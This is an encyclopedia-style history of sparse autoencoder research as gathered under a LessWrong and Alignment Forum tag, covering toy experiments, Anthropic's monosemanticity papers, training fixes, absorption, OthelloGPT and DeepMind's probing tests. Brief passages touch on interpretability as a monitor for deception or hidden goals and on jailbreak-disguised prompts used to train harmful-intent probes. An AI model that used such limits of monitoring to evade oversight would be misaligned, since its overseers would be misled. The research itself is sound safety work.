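# The Sparse Autoencoders Tag on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

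## The tag page and the first posts, December 2022 to October 2023

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can interpret. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. From late 2022, much of the discussion of the method took place on LessWrong, a web forum for rationality and artificial intelligence, and on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for research on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. Both sites have a page that collects posts on SAEs, where a reader can follow much of the argument.

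### The page

LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* tag page has a two-sentence description followed by a list of posts that users have filed under the tag. The first sentence defines SAEs as an "unsupervised technique" for splitting a neural network's activations into interpretable parts, often called features, that add up to the original activations. "Unsupervised" means that the data needs no labels. The second sentence, which is missing a word, adds that SAEs may be useful for interpretability and related alignment work. A copy from April 2026 lists Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher, as the last editor, on 6 April 2024. The Alignment Forum's version lists Joseph Isaac Bloom as the writer.

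Users add posts to the tag. LessWrong's *Quick Guide to Tagging* describes a button under each post for adding a tag, and a vote on how relevant the tag is. Bloom did much of the early tagging. In a May 2024 copy of the page's edit history, Bloom had tagged 11 of the 18 posts shown, and a few authors had tagged their own. The page exists on both sites because the LessWrong team built and maintains the Alignment Forum. According to the Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*, the two sites share a codebase and a database. Alignment Forum posts appear on LessWrong automatically, but a LessWrong post appears on the Alignment Forum only if a member there promotes it.

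The April 2026 list holds about 177 posts, most of them from 2023 to 2025. The collection is loose, so the total is a fair sign of interest but not a reliable count of research results. For example, it includes "LLMs are likely not conscious", and it lists twice a post on whether SAE features carry over to LLaVA, a model that handles images as well as text.

### Features and superposition

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the network computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Interpreting these numbers one neuron at a time often fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

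The alternative is to look for directions in the space of activations. A feature is a property of the input that the network is thought to represent, usually as one of these directions. On this view, each activation is a weighted sum of a few such directions. *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* (2023), by the forum user Robert_AIZI, gives an idealised example in which two parts of a "royal" direction, half a part of "male" and three parts of "young" add up to something like "prince".

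A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs to represent far more properties than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained small networks on artificial data and found that when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, a network can store more of them than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, because activity along one direction also registers faintly along its neighbours.

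Overlap makes the features hard to recover. When there are more features than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of them can add up to the same activation. Sparsity makes the problem solvable, as a small example in Robert_AIZI's explainer shows. Three feature directions lie in a plane, and only one is active at a time, always with a positive value. Every activation then lies on one of three rays, so its position shows which feature was active and how strongly.

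### How a sparse autoencoder works

Training an SAE is a way of searching for such directions with nothing to go on except the activations. An encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of values z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x′ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b. In the early work f is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is a latent, and the column of W_dec that belongs to it is the latent's direction. The columns together form the dictionary. The quantity that training drives down is

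loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ S(z)

where ‖x − x′‖² is the squared reconstruction error, S is a sparsity penalty and λ sets the balance between them. The most literal penalty is L0, the number of latents that are not zero. A count changes in jumps, however, which gives gradient-based training nothing to follow, so the early papers used L1, the sum of the latents' absolute values. They also held each dictionary direction to length one. Otherwise training could cut the penalty for free by shrinking the latents and stretching the directions to match.

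The activation (3, 4) illustrates the effect of the penalty. A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild it exactly, with values 3 and 4. A dictionary with the direction (0.6, 0.8) can also rebuild it exactly, using that direction alone with value 5. The reconstruction error is zero both times, so the losses differ only in the penalty. The L1 penalty is 7 for the pair and 5 for the single direction, and the L0 penalty is 2 for the pair and 1 for the single direction. The single direction therefore gives the lower loss under either penalty.

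That remains true if the network really holds two separate concepts, one along each axis. Suppose they often occur together, in roughly the same proportion. An SAE with a latent to spare can then lower its loss by giving the combination a latent of its own, and a researcher who reads the dictionary will find one concept where the network has two. Nothing in the loss refers to how the network uses its activations. (L1 also pulls values down: for the single direction the loss is (5 − v)² + λv, which is smallest at v = 5 − λ/2, short of the true 5. Later training methods dealt with this.)

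### A test with known answers

The oldest post on the list, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, dates from 13 December 2022. It is an interim report on work that Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge did at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so they began with artificial data whose features they knew. According to Robert_AIZI's explainer, they drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to serve as features and made about 15 million artificial activations, each a sum of around five directions with random strengths. They made some features more common than others and made some tend to occur together.

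To score an SAE, they took each true direction, found the dictionary direction closest to it, and averaged the closeness of these best matches. For true directions g₁ to g_h and dictionary directions d_j, the score is

(1/h) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(gᵢ, dⱼ)

The score equals 1 when the dictionary contains every true direction. With a penalty λ between about 0.03 and 0.3, the SAE recovered almost all of them, and a dictionary up to eight times larger than necessary did little harm. This surprised the authors, who thought an SAE might learn to reconstruct the data well from the wrong directions. That did happen when the penalty was too low, so a low reconstruction error does not prove that the dictionary is right.

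The success also depends on the assumption that the data are sparse sums of fixed directions. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge built their toy data that way, but it is uncertain whether a language model's activations have that form.

When they turned to a real model, a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters that they had trained on Wikipedia text, the signs that had indicated the right dictionary size on the toy data no longer agreed. One sign was dead latents, which never activate and which had appeared once the dictionary had more entries than there were features. None appeared in the language model even with the largest dictionary, which would imply more than 100,000 features in a model with 256 dimensions. Another sign was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, which they took as evidence of correctness because there are many possible wrong dictionaries and only one right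 one. The dictionaries for the language model mostly disagreed. Robert_AIZI doubted this test even on the toy data, where agreement seemed to peak for a dictionary half the right size, and conjectured that a small dictionary learns the most common features first.

Sharkey later regretted publishing the 100,000 figure, which many readers took more seriously than the warnings around it, and strongly suspected that the team had not trained the language-model SAEs for long enough. A follow-up, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2023), *Minor sparse coding update*, used a far smaller model, with a residual dimension of 16, and the toy and real results looked more alike. It also gave the first look at what the latents responded to. In a random sample of 31, some responded to Greek letters, commas after numbers, or the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" and "Dr". The authors marked six of the 31 as polysemantic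 or possibly so. They did not mark one that responded to both "rational" and "terrorist".

Conjecture's code was proprietary, so *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) repeated the toy experiment with public code, and the technique worked again. Nobody had yet shown that the method found anything important in a language model large enough to be useful.

### Pythia, September 2023

The next founding work is easy to cite wrongly because it has two titles and two first authors. The forum post of 21 September 2023 is titled "Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models", but the accompanying paper has "Features" in place of "Directions". The paper is by Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Logan Riggs, Robert Huben and Lee Sharkey. Huben listed no affiliation. The others listed EleutherAI, an open research group; MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers;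 the Bristol AI Safety Centre; and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that Sharkey had joined. The conference version, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), puts Huben first and lists Riggs as Logan Smith. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic call the group "our colleagues", but none of the five listed Anthropic as an affiliation.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained SAEs on the 70-million- and 410-million-parameter versions of Pythia, an openly available family of language models. They worked mainly on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, which has 512 numbers per token in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger. Their decoder was the transpose of the encoder's matrix, so the SAE used the same direction to detect a feature and to rebuild it. Training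 took under an hour on a single graphics processor.

They scored interpretability automatically, using a procedure from OpenAI. GPT-4 reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a description of it. A second model, given only the description, predicts how active the latent will be on each token of other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. GPT-4 described the third as "instances of the letter 'W'" and words that begin with it.

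On average the SAE latents scored well above single neurons, random directions and the directions from two standard methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA), but the advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 of the smaller model ICA did about as well, and in the final layer the SAE gave hardly any improvement. The paper offered two possible explanations. SAEs may work less well in later layers, or the scoring may be at fault, since late features are often easier to explain by their effect on the output, which the describing model is not shown.

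Their other main test was causal. A model that reads "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" should continue with "Bob". The researchers ran Pythia-410M on this sentence and on a variant with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". They then copied latent values from the variant into the original run, a few at a time, and measured how close the predictions came to the variant's. They needed to change fewer SAE latents than PCA directions to get equally close. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, a useful control that ties the result to sparsity rather than to the autoencoder itself. When they removed a latent that responds to apostrophes, the model's score for a following "s" dropped, as expected.

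However, the SAE loses some information. When the team replaced the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's version, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 25 to 40. They also varied the penalty and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no bend in the curve that would suggest where to set it. In an appendix, they took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse parts. That counts against the hope that a good enough SAE will converge on the network's own list of features.

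### Towards Monosemanticity, October 2023

Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who is not one of the paper's 24 authors, posted a link to it the next day. That post has the highest score on the April 2026 list, with 289 points from readers' votes, compared with 159 for the Pythia post and 155 for the interim report.

Bricken and colleagues chose a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons in its MLP, the block that processes each token's vector separately. They said it was the simplest language model they did not understand. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from those neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Most of the analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 latents, of which 168 never fired on 100 million examples and 292 fired so rarely that the team set them aside.

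The most careful evidence in "Towards Monosemanticity" comes from a handful of latents that the team says it picked because they were easy to analyze. One responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Switching the latent off made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No single neuron behaves this way. When the team trained a second transformer from a different random initialization, its SAE had a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the original Arabic latent. Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a latent and its best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

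"Towards Monosemanticity" used human and machine ratings to assess how interpretable the typical latent was. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median latent scored 12, on a scale where the authors considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn could not guess what it stood for. In a separate test, Anthropic's model Claude used descriptions of latents and neurons to predict which tokens each one makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing gives 50%.

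To measure how much of the layer these latents account for, the authors replaced the MLP's output with the SAE's reconstruction. This raised the model's prediction loss by only 21% as much as deleting the output did, so they describe the SAE as recovering 79% of the loss. A dictionary with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. They advised readers to treat these figures with considerable caution, because each further gain may need ever more latents and because some latents are not cleanly interpretable.

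Larger dictionaries also produced more specific latents. A dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A dictionary with 4,096 had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text, a distinction the researchers hadn't been looking for. A dictionary with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts, such as "the" in physics. This may be an example of the (3, 4) problem in a real network. Even if a network represented "the" and "physics" separately, an SAE would reach a sparser description by giving the pair its own latent. Bricken and colleagues granted that their L1 penalty may push too far towards sparsity. But they thought it likely that the network does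 represent some such pairs directly, because a dedicated feature allows sharper predictions about the next word than the sum of two general ones.

They also asked whether the latents describe the model or merely the text it reads. As a control, they trained an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Many of its latents responded to single tokens, and they could make little sense of the rest. They concluded that training had given the real model a richer structure. But *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found broadly similar SAE quality metrics for random and trained transformers, across model sizes and layers. This weakens any argument that rests on interpretability scores alone, including part of the argument from Pythia. It is less of a problem for the experiments in which switching a latent off or forcing it on changed the output in the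 expected way, because the SAE isn't trained on the model's output.

Both 2023 papers compared SAE latents with neurons and with directions found by other unsupervised methods. Neither tested whether latents do a practical job better than a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. It was also unclear how well the method would scale. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an SAE with 100 latents per neuron, on one layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters, and that training it might take more compute than training the model under study. They were still optimistic, and described much of the remaining work as an engineering and scaling problem of the kind that AI companies are good at.

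Sharkey reviewed the interim report after both papers had appeared, and expected SAEs to stay central to the field for the foreseeable future. He also criticized SAEs in the review, writing that they "probably don't learn the most functionally relevant features", that the features they do learn are probably too fine-grained, and that a dictionary by itself does not explain how its features interact to produce an answer.

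## Open tools, better training and known faults, October 2023 to December 2024

Within six months of "Towards Monosemanticity", a newcomer could study SAEs without training one. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, took the first step on 23 October 2023 by releasing two trained SAEs, a tutorial and some rough training code in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (Nanda, 2023). Each SAE had 16,384 latents, and Nanda trained them on an openly available one-layer model in about 12 hours on a single graphics card.

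Anthropic's main result held up. Excluding latents that almost never fired, six of the first eight Nanda examined seemed interpretable, including one for phrases such as "and I". By Anthropic's measure, the SAE recovered 92% of the loss. But replacing the layer with its average activation, which is the same for any text, recovers 25%, so the measure overstates how well an SAE performs.

About 60% of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these had the same encoder direction. One commenter suggested that these latents were useless and that training pushed them to fire as rarely as possible, so they all drifted towards a direction that almost no activation points along. Nanda found this persuasive.

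*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024), posted by Joseph Bloom on 2 February 2024, released 12 SAEs that together covered a whole model. Each had about 25,000 latents, and the release included code and thousands of dashboards, pages showing the text on which a latent fires. GPT-2 Small is an old OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily. Training one of these SAEs took about three hours, while a larger one had taken 20 hours the week before. Bloom at first gave much of the credit to "ghost gradients", a trick for reviving dead latents, but then found a bug in the implementation. The SAEs were still good, partly because smaller dictionaries have fewer dead latents.

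Neuronpedia let people explore such SAEs in a web browser. The site began as a game in which players explained neurons. Johnny Lin and Joseph Bloom (2024) relaunched it as a research platform on 25 March 2024 in *Announcing Neuronpedia*, with a year of funding from the Long-Term Future Fund. It already hosted more than 600,000 dashboards for GPT-2 Small. Users could enter their own text to test whether a latent responded as its label suggested, which matters because the examples that activate a latent most strongly can mislead. Lin and Bloom answered the question "what if SAEs suck?" by saying they hoped the site would help people find that out quickly.

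### Scaling Monosemanticity and Golden Gate Claude

Interest peaked in May 2024, when Anthropic published "Scaling Monosemanticity". The paper described SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. One latent was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of the model with this latent held at a high value, and it brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

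Robert_AIZI (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, welcomed the results but objected to the label "Golden Gate Bridge feature", because most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The name fits only the strong activations, so naming latents after their top examples gives a false sense of security. The public demonstration does not address this objection, since it forced the latent to a high value, where the name fits.

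Robert_AIZI was also surprised by the size of the dictionaries. If Sonnet's residual stream were as wide as GPT-3's, at about 12,000 dimensions, the largest SAE would have about 2,800 latents per dimension. The Pythia team, to which Robert_AIZI belonged, had mostly used two per dimension.

### Shrinkage and how to avoid it

Larger dictionaries did not fix a basic defect of the L1 penalty, which tends to pull latent values down. Researchers call this shrinkage, or feature suppression. With a penalty weight λ of 1, a latent whose true value is 5 settles at 4.5, because the total loss (squared error plus penalty) is 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75 there, compared with 0 + 5 = 5 at the true value. Every value in this example drops by 0.5, stopping at zero, so weak features lose the largest share. A true value of 1 becomes 0.5, and anything below 0.5 becomes 0. Multiplying all the values by one constant can't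 undo that.

The L1 penalty discourages the SAE from using many latents, but it also penalizes the size of each latent's value. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) separated these two effects. In a Gated SAE, one part of the encoder decides whether a latent is on and another part sets its value. The L1 penalty applies only to the on/off part, so the value can reach 5. Rajamanoharan explained in a comment that L1 seems adequate for teaching an encoder which features are present, even if it gets their sizes wrong.

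Three other designs appeared in June and July 2024:

- **TopK**, from OpenAI, drops the penalty. It keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. Nothing pulls the survivors down, but a simple token gets as many latents as a complicated one.
- **JumpReLU**, from Google DeepMind, gives each latent a learned threshold. A value below the threshold becomes zero and a value above it passes through unchanged. The penalty is on L0, so 4.5 costs as much as 5 and there is no gain from shrinking. Training relies on an approximate gradient near the threshold.
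- **BatchTopK** applies the TopK rule to a whole batch of tokens. With k = 3 and two tokens there are six places to fill, and one token might take five of them.

These methods soon reached other researchers. On 31 July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced *Gemma Scope*, a release of hundreds of SAEs for two sizes of its open model Gemma 2, with a demonstration on Neuronpedia. All four designs correct the sizes of the values, but they still reward an SAE for using few latents, which leaves the incentive to merge concepts, as in the (3, 4) example.

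### Errors that do more harm than noise

Bloom had described the reconstructions of GPT-2 Small as "pretty good". The model's loss was about 3.3 normally and between 3.32 and 3.57 with an SAE's output inserted at one layer. A reader replied that an increase of 0.3 is roughly the difference in loss between Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and that a single SAE had caused it. Bloom agreed that the scores were good only compared with earlier ones.

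In March 2024, Wes Gurnee used the same SAEs to test whether their errors do more damage than random ones. Gurnee replaced the model's true activation with either the SAE's output or a random point at the same distance from that activation, then measured how far the next-word probabilities moved. If an SAE lost only unimportant detail, its output should move them no further than the random point. Over 2 million tokens, the SAE's output moved them 2.2 to 4.5 times as far. Shrinkage did not cause the gap, and the gap remained when Gurnee altered a single token. For SAEs on attention layers, which make up a smaller part of the model's state, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

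So a lower reconstruction error does not necessarily mean a more faithful SAE. But the comparison with random directions may be too harsh. Most random directions in a 768-dimensional space may have little effect on the model, so almost any structured change would look harmful by comparison. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, posted in September 2024, used more realistic perturbations and did not find the SAE errors unusually damaging.

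Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SAE reconstruction errors. They found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector, and that larger SAEs mostly did poorly on the same passages as smaller ones. They proposed that the SAE itself introduces part of the remaining error, which a bigger dictionary would not necessarily remove.

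### The Othello test

Another way to test an SAE is to check whether it finds features already known to be in the model. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on the moves of Othello games, and its activations encode the state of the board. Researchers had shown this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled activations. The probes can classify each of the 64 squares as empty, occupied by the player to move, or occupied by the opponent.

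In *Research Report: Sparse Autoencoders find only 9/180 board state features in OthelloGPT*, Robert_AIZI (2024) trained an OthelloGPT model with 25 million parameters and then an SAE with 1,024 latents on its sixth layer. The report compares probes with SAE latents by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The probes scored above 0.9 on 180 of the 192 combinations of square and state. Only nine of those 180 had an SAE latent that also scored above 0.9, and all nine concerned whether a square was empty or occupied. Other latents had clear meanings that were not among the combinations tested, such as one that fired when five squares in a column, F2 to F6, were all white.

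After comments from Bloom and others, Robert_AIZI trained SAEs on earlier layers, with separate encoder and decoder directions, and raised the headline count to 33 of 180. The model was weaker than the original OthelloGPT, with a 5% error rate on legal moves compared with 0.01%. This probably doesn't explain the low count, because another group reported very similar results at layer 6 of the original model.

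Bloom's deeper objection was that "you don't get to pick the ontology". A probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it in that form. Robert_AIZI answered that this was the worry, because an SAE might find many interpretable latents and still miss concepts that the network holds and people understand. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) is closer to Bloom's view, arguing that SAEs give a better account of OthelloGPT's compositional features, while probes mainly detect what is useful for classification.

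Because of this dispute, the 147 missing features are limited evidence of how the network itself works. They matter more to someone who wants to use an SAE to find a particular concept, because a probe found all of them.

### Absorption

An SAE latent for the right concept can still miss some cases of it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested latents that seem to detect a token's first letter. Every token's first letter is known, so they could count how often a latent fired wrongly and how often it failed to fire. Some latents looked like clean detectors for a letter but failed to fire on particular tokens that begin with it. A more specific latent fired on those tokens instead, a fault the researchers called feature absorption.

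A small calculation shows why training produces it. Let s and t be perpendicular unit vectors, where s represents "begins with S" and t represents everything else about the token "short". The activation is s + t on "short" and, for simplicity, just s on other S-words.

| Dictionary | Active on "short" | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s and t | both latents, at 1 each | 2 | 2 |
| s and (s + t)/√2 | the second latent, at √2 | 1 | 1.41 |

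Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, but the second scores lower on either penalty. To get that lower score, the S latent must be zero on "short". The encoder can do this by taking the dot product with s − t, which is 1 on ordinary S-words and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short".

The S latent remains in the dictionary, unlike the concept that could vanish in the (3, 4) example. Every example on which it fires looks right, so a researcher who checks only those examples won't notice the ones it misses. Such misses would be serious for a latent meant to warn of deception. Chanin and colleagues found that changing the size or sparsity of the SAE was not enough to solve the problem.

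Absorption depends on the encoder and decoder having different directions. If the S latent must use s for both, its value on "short" is 1 and it fires. In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* (2024), the same researchers found that tying the two directions together removed absorption in their artificial data. Tying has a drawback, though. Nanda had argued that when features overlap, the best direction for detecting a feature differs from the best one for rebuilding it, and in the replication the encoder and decoder directions had a median cosine similarity of only 0.5.

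### Smaller parts and nested dictionaries

Absorption and feature splitting both suggest that a single latent can combine several concepts. "Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs", posted in August 2024, tested this by training a second SAE, or meta-SAE, to reconstruct each of the first SAE's decoder directions from a few shared parts. It split a latent for Einstein, for example, into parts related to science, fame and Germany. The result counts against the idea that latents are the basic units of a network's computation. It doesn't show that the smaller parts are the basic units instead, because the meta-SAE is also trained to favor sparse descriptions.

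Matryoshka SAEs, named after nested Russian dolls, were an attempt to keep general and specific concepts in one dictionary. They are trained so that the first few latents can rebuild the activation on their own, as can a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. LessWrong's list has two posts on them from December 2024, the first by Noa Nabeshima.

This works against absorption. Suppose the smallest group contains the S latent but not the one for "short". On "short", the group's squared error is ‖s + t‖² = 2 if the S latent does not fire, and ‖t‖² = 1 if it fires at 1. Training therefore favours firing, and the later latent can supply t. On SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than other designs on the usual measures but much better at separating concepts, and this advantage grew with SAE size.

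The small groups create a new problem. If "short" is common and there is room for only one latent, the direction with the lowest average error is tilted from s towards t. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features mixes correlated features together in this way. They attribute this to the reconstruction term of the loss, whereas absorption comes from the sparsity term. A Matryoshka SAE is exposed to hedging because its inner dictionaries are deliberately narrow.

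### The strong feature hypothesis

These repairs assume that there is a correct list of features to recover. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, questioned that assumption on 2 August 2024. Smith worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity. The essay has 235 points on the April 2026 list. It sets out a view that Smith thought much SAE research relied on without stating:

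1. Networks store more features than they have dimensions, through superposition.
2. All, or nearly all, of the features a network uses are directions in its activation space.
3. Each of those directions has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation.
4. A large enough catalogue of directions would therefore describe the whole computation, and researchers could make a model safe by checking every entry.

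Smith had few objections to superposition and accepted a weaker form of premise 2, that many features are directions. Examples such as the Arabic latent support this weaker form, but no number of them would show that everything in the network works that way.

Smith disputed premise 3, arguing that there is no natural list of simple concepts. "Dog" might be one concept or a combination of breeds. If a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape, a large SAE could learn nine latents, one for each combination, and describe the data perfectly while missing that the network represents colour and shape separately. Some parts of a computation may also have no meaning in terms of the text. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which makes sense only to someone who understands the program. Ranking latents by how interpretable their top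 examples look would miss a latent that works like this counter.

The argument against the strong form of premise 2 comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system can have knowledge without storing it explicitly. A chess program may prefer one move because a long search through later positions favoured it, even if no part of the program contains that reason. Bacteria behave as if they aim to reproduce, without representing that aim anywhere. If a language model pursued a goal in this way, there might be no "goal" direction for an SAE to find. Smith concluded that SAEs could still reveal examples of worrying behaviour but could not guarantee that none remained.

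A commenter raised the best objection, that existing experiments cannot distinguish a network that violates premise 2 from one that satisfies it with directions nobody can interpret. Smith replied that a mechanism with a clear function that does not break down into single directions would count against the premise, and pointed to evidence of features that need more than one dimension. But Smith conceded that a defender could rescue the hypothesis by loosening the definition of "feature". The essay's examples have a related weakness, because they show that knowledge can exist without an explicit representation but not how much of a language model's knowledge does. Smith acknowledged that the chess example relies on a search procedure that is not built into most language models.

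In a later review, Smith wrote that the title should have said "is wrong", and gave more weight to a different argument. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something must explain how the feature understands the concept, and pointing to another feature raises the same question again. This is a reason not to treat a label as an explanation. The argument is compatible with Smith's own view that a direction gets its meaning from how the rest of the network uses it. Smith also admitted hedging in 2024 to avoid writing a post called "here's why SAEs are doomed", and still thought that SAEs were useful for exploring and debugging models.

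## DeepMind's negative results and the dispute over them, early 2025

The tests described so far measure how well an SAE rebuilds activations and check whether its latents mean what their labels suggest. By late 2024, some researchers wanted a different kind of evidence. They looked for downstream tasks, which people can describe without mentioning interpretability, and tested whether SAEs did better on them than simpler methods, called baselines.

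### Probing 113 datasets

The first large study compared ordinary probes, like those in the Othello test, with SAE probes, which use a small set of latents instead of the raw activations. If latents match real concepts, a probe limited to a few of them should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

In November 2024, after a two-week project on about 60 datasets, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels reported that SAE probes helped when training examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. An April 2025 copy of the tag page lists their post as "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" In their March 2025 follow-up, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they called the results "substantially more negative".

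In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with five baseline methods on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They took activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. To build an SAE probe, they kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, then fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines, which included logistic regression and a small neural network, used the raw activations.

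Anyone who tries many probes and reports the best test score will sometimes see an SAE win by luck. To prevent this, the researchers picked the best method on separate validation data and only then scored it on the test data. They did this with the baselines alone and again with SAE probes added. The difference measures how much SAE probes add for someone who already has the usual tools. SAE probes had earlier scored highest on some noisy datasets, but part of that success disappeared because the researchers could not reliably tell from the validation data which method would win.

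The researchers expected SAEs to lose when labelled data was plentiful, so they also tested four conditions in which an ordinary probe might struggle.

| Condition | How the team created it | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training examples, balanced classes | Slight drop when added to the baselines |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain when added |
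| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain when added |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | Worse on average than logistic regression |
| Covariate shift | Test texts of a different kind, for eight datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

The validation data no longer resembled the test data in the last two conditions, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. They got similar results on Llama 3.1 8B, where they repeated everything except the covariate-shift test.

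In the covariate-shift test, one latent scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.64 on French translations because it does not respond to the French phrase at all. Kantamneni and Engels had earlier traced failures of this kind to the SAEs' mostly English training data, so this one may be fixable.

Their results also conflicted with an October 2024 report by Bricken and others at Anthropic, who had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset about biological misuse. Bricken's team took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When Kantamneni's team copied this approach, the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they let the baseline also use the whole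 prompt, through a probe that learns which tokens to attend to.

The team also compared eight SAE designs, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka SAEs. Newer designs tended to do slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Much of the engineering work of 2024 had aimed at better reconstruction for a given sparsity, and those gains had not carried over, at least on this task.

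### The DeepMind test

On 26 March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The post carried weight because this team had developed Gated and JumpReLU SAEs and released Gemma Scope. But it was not a fully independent check on the 113-dataset study, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both.

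The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests. They expected linear probes to do better on familiar kinds of prompt, but predicted that a probe on one or a few SAE latents would generalise better to unfamiliar ones. They assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and that an SAE would have latents for these. A probe on so few latents would then pick up the relevant concepts and be less likely to rely on accidental cues.

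The training set combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. The team disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get past a model's refusals, and placed harmful-looking text inside harmless tasks. The label depended on what the user wanted, whether or not the model would refuse. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test used datasets and kinds of alteration that were absent from the training set. There were 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 OOD examples.

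All the probes read layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the version tuned for conversation. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for this model had been trained on general text formatted as user prompts, with no real replies from the model. The team worried that this put the SAEs at a disadvantage, so they trained new ones from scratch on conversations and fine-tuned existing ones on them. Both approaches helped about equally. The team used the fine-tuned SAEs for the main results because these were quicker to train.

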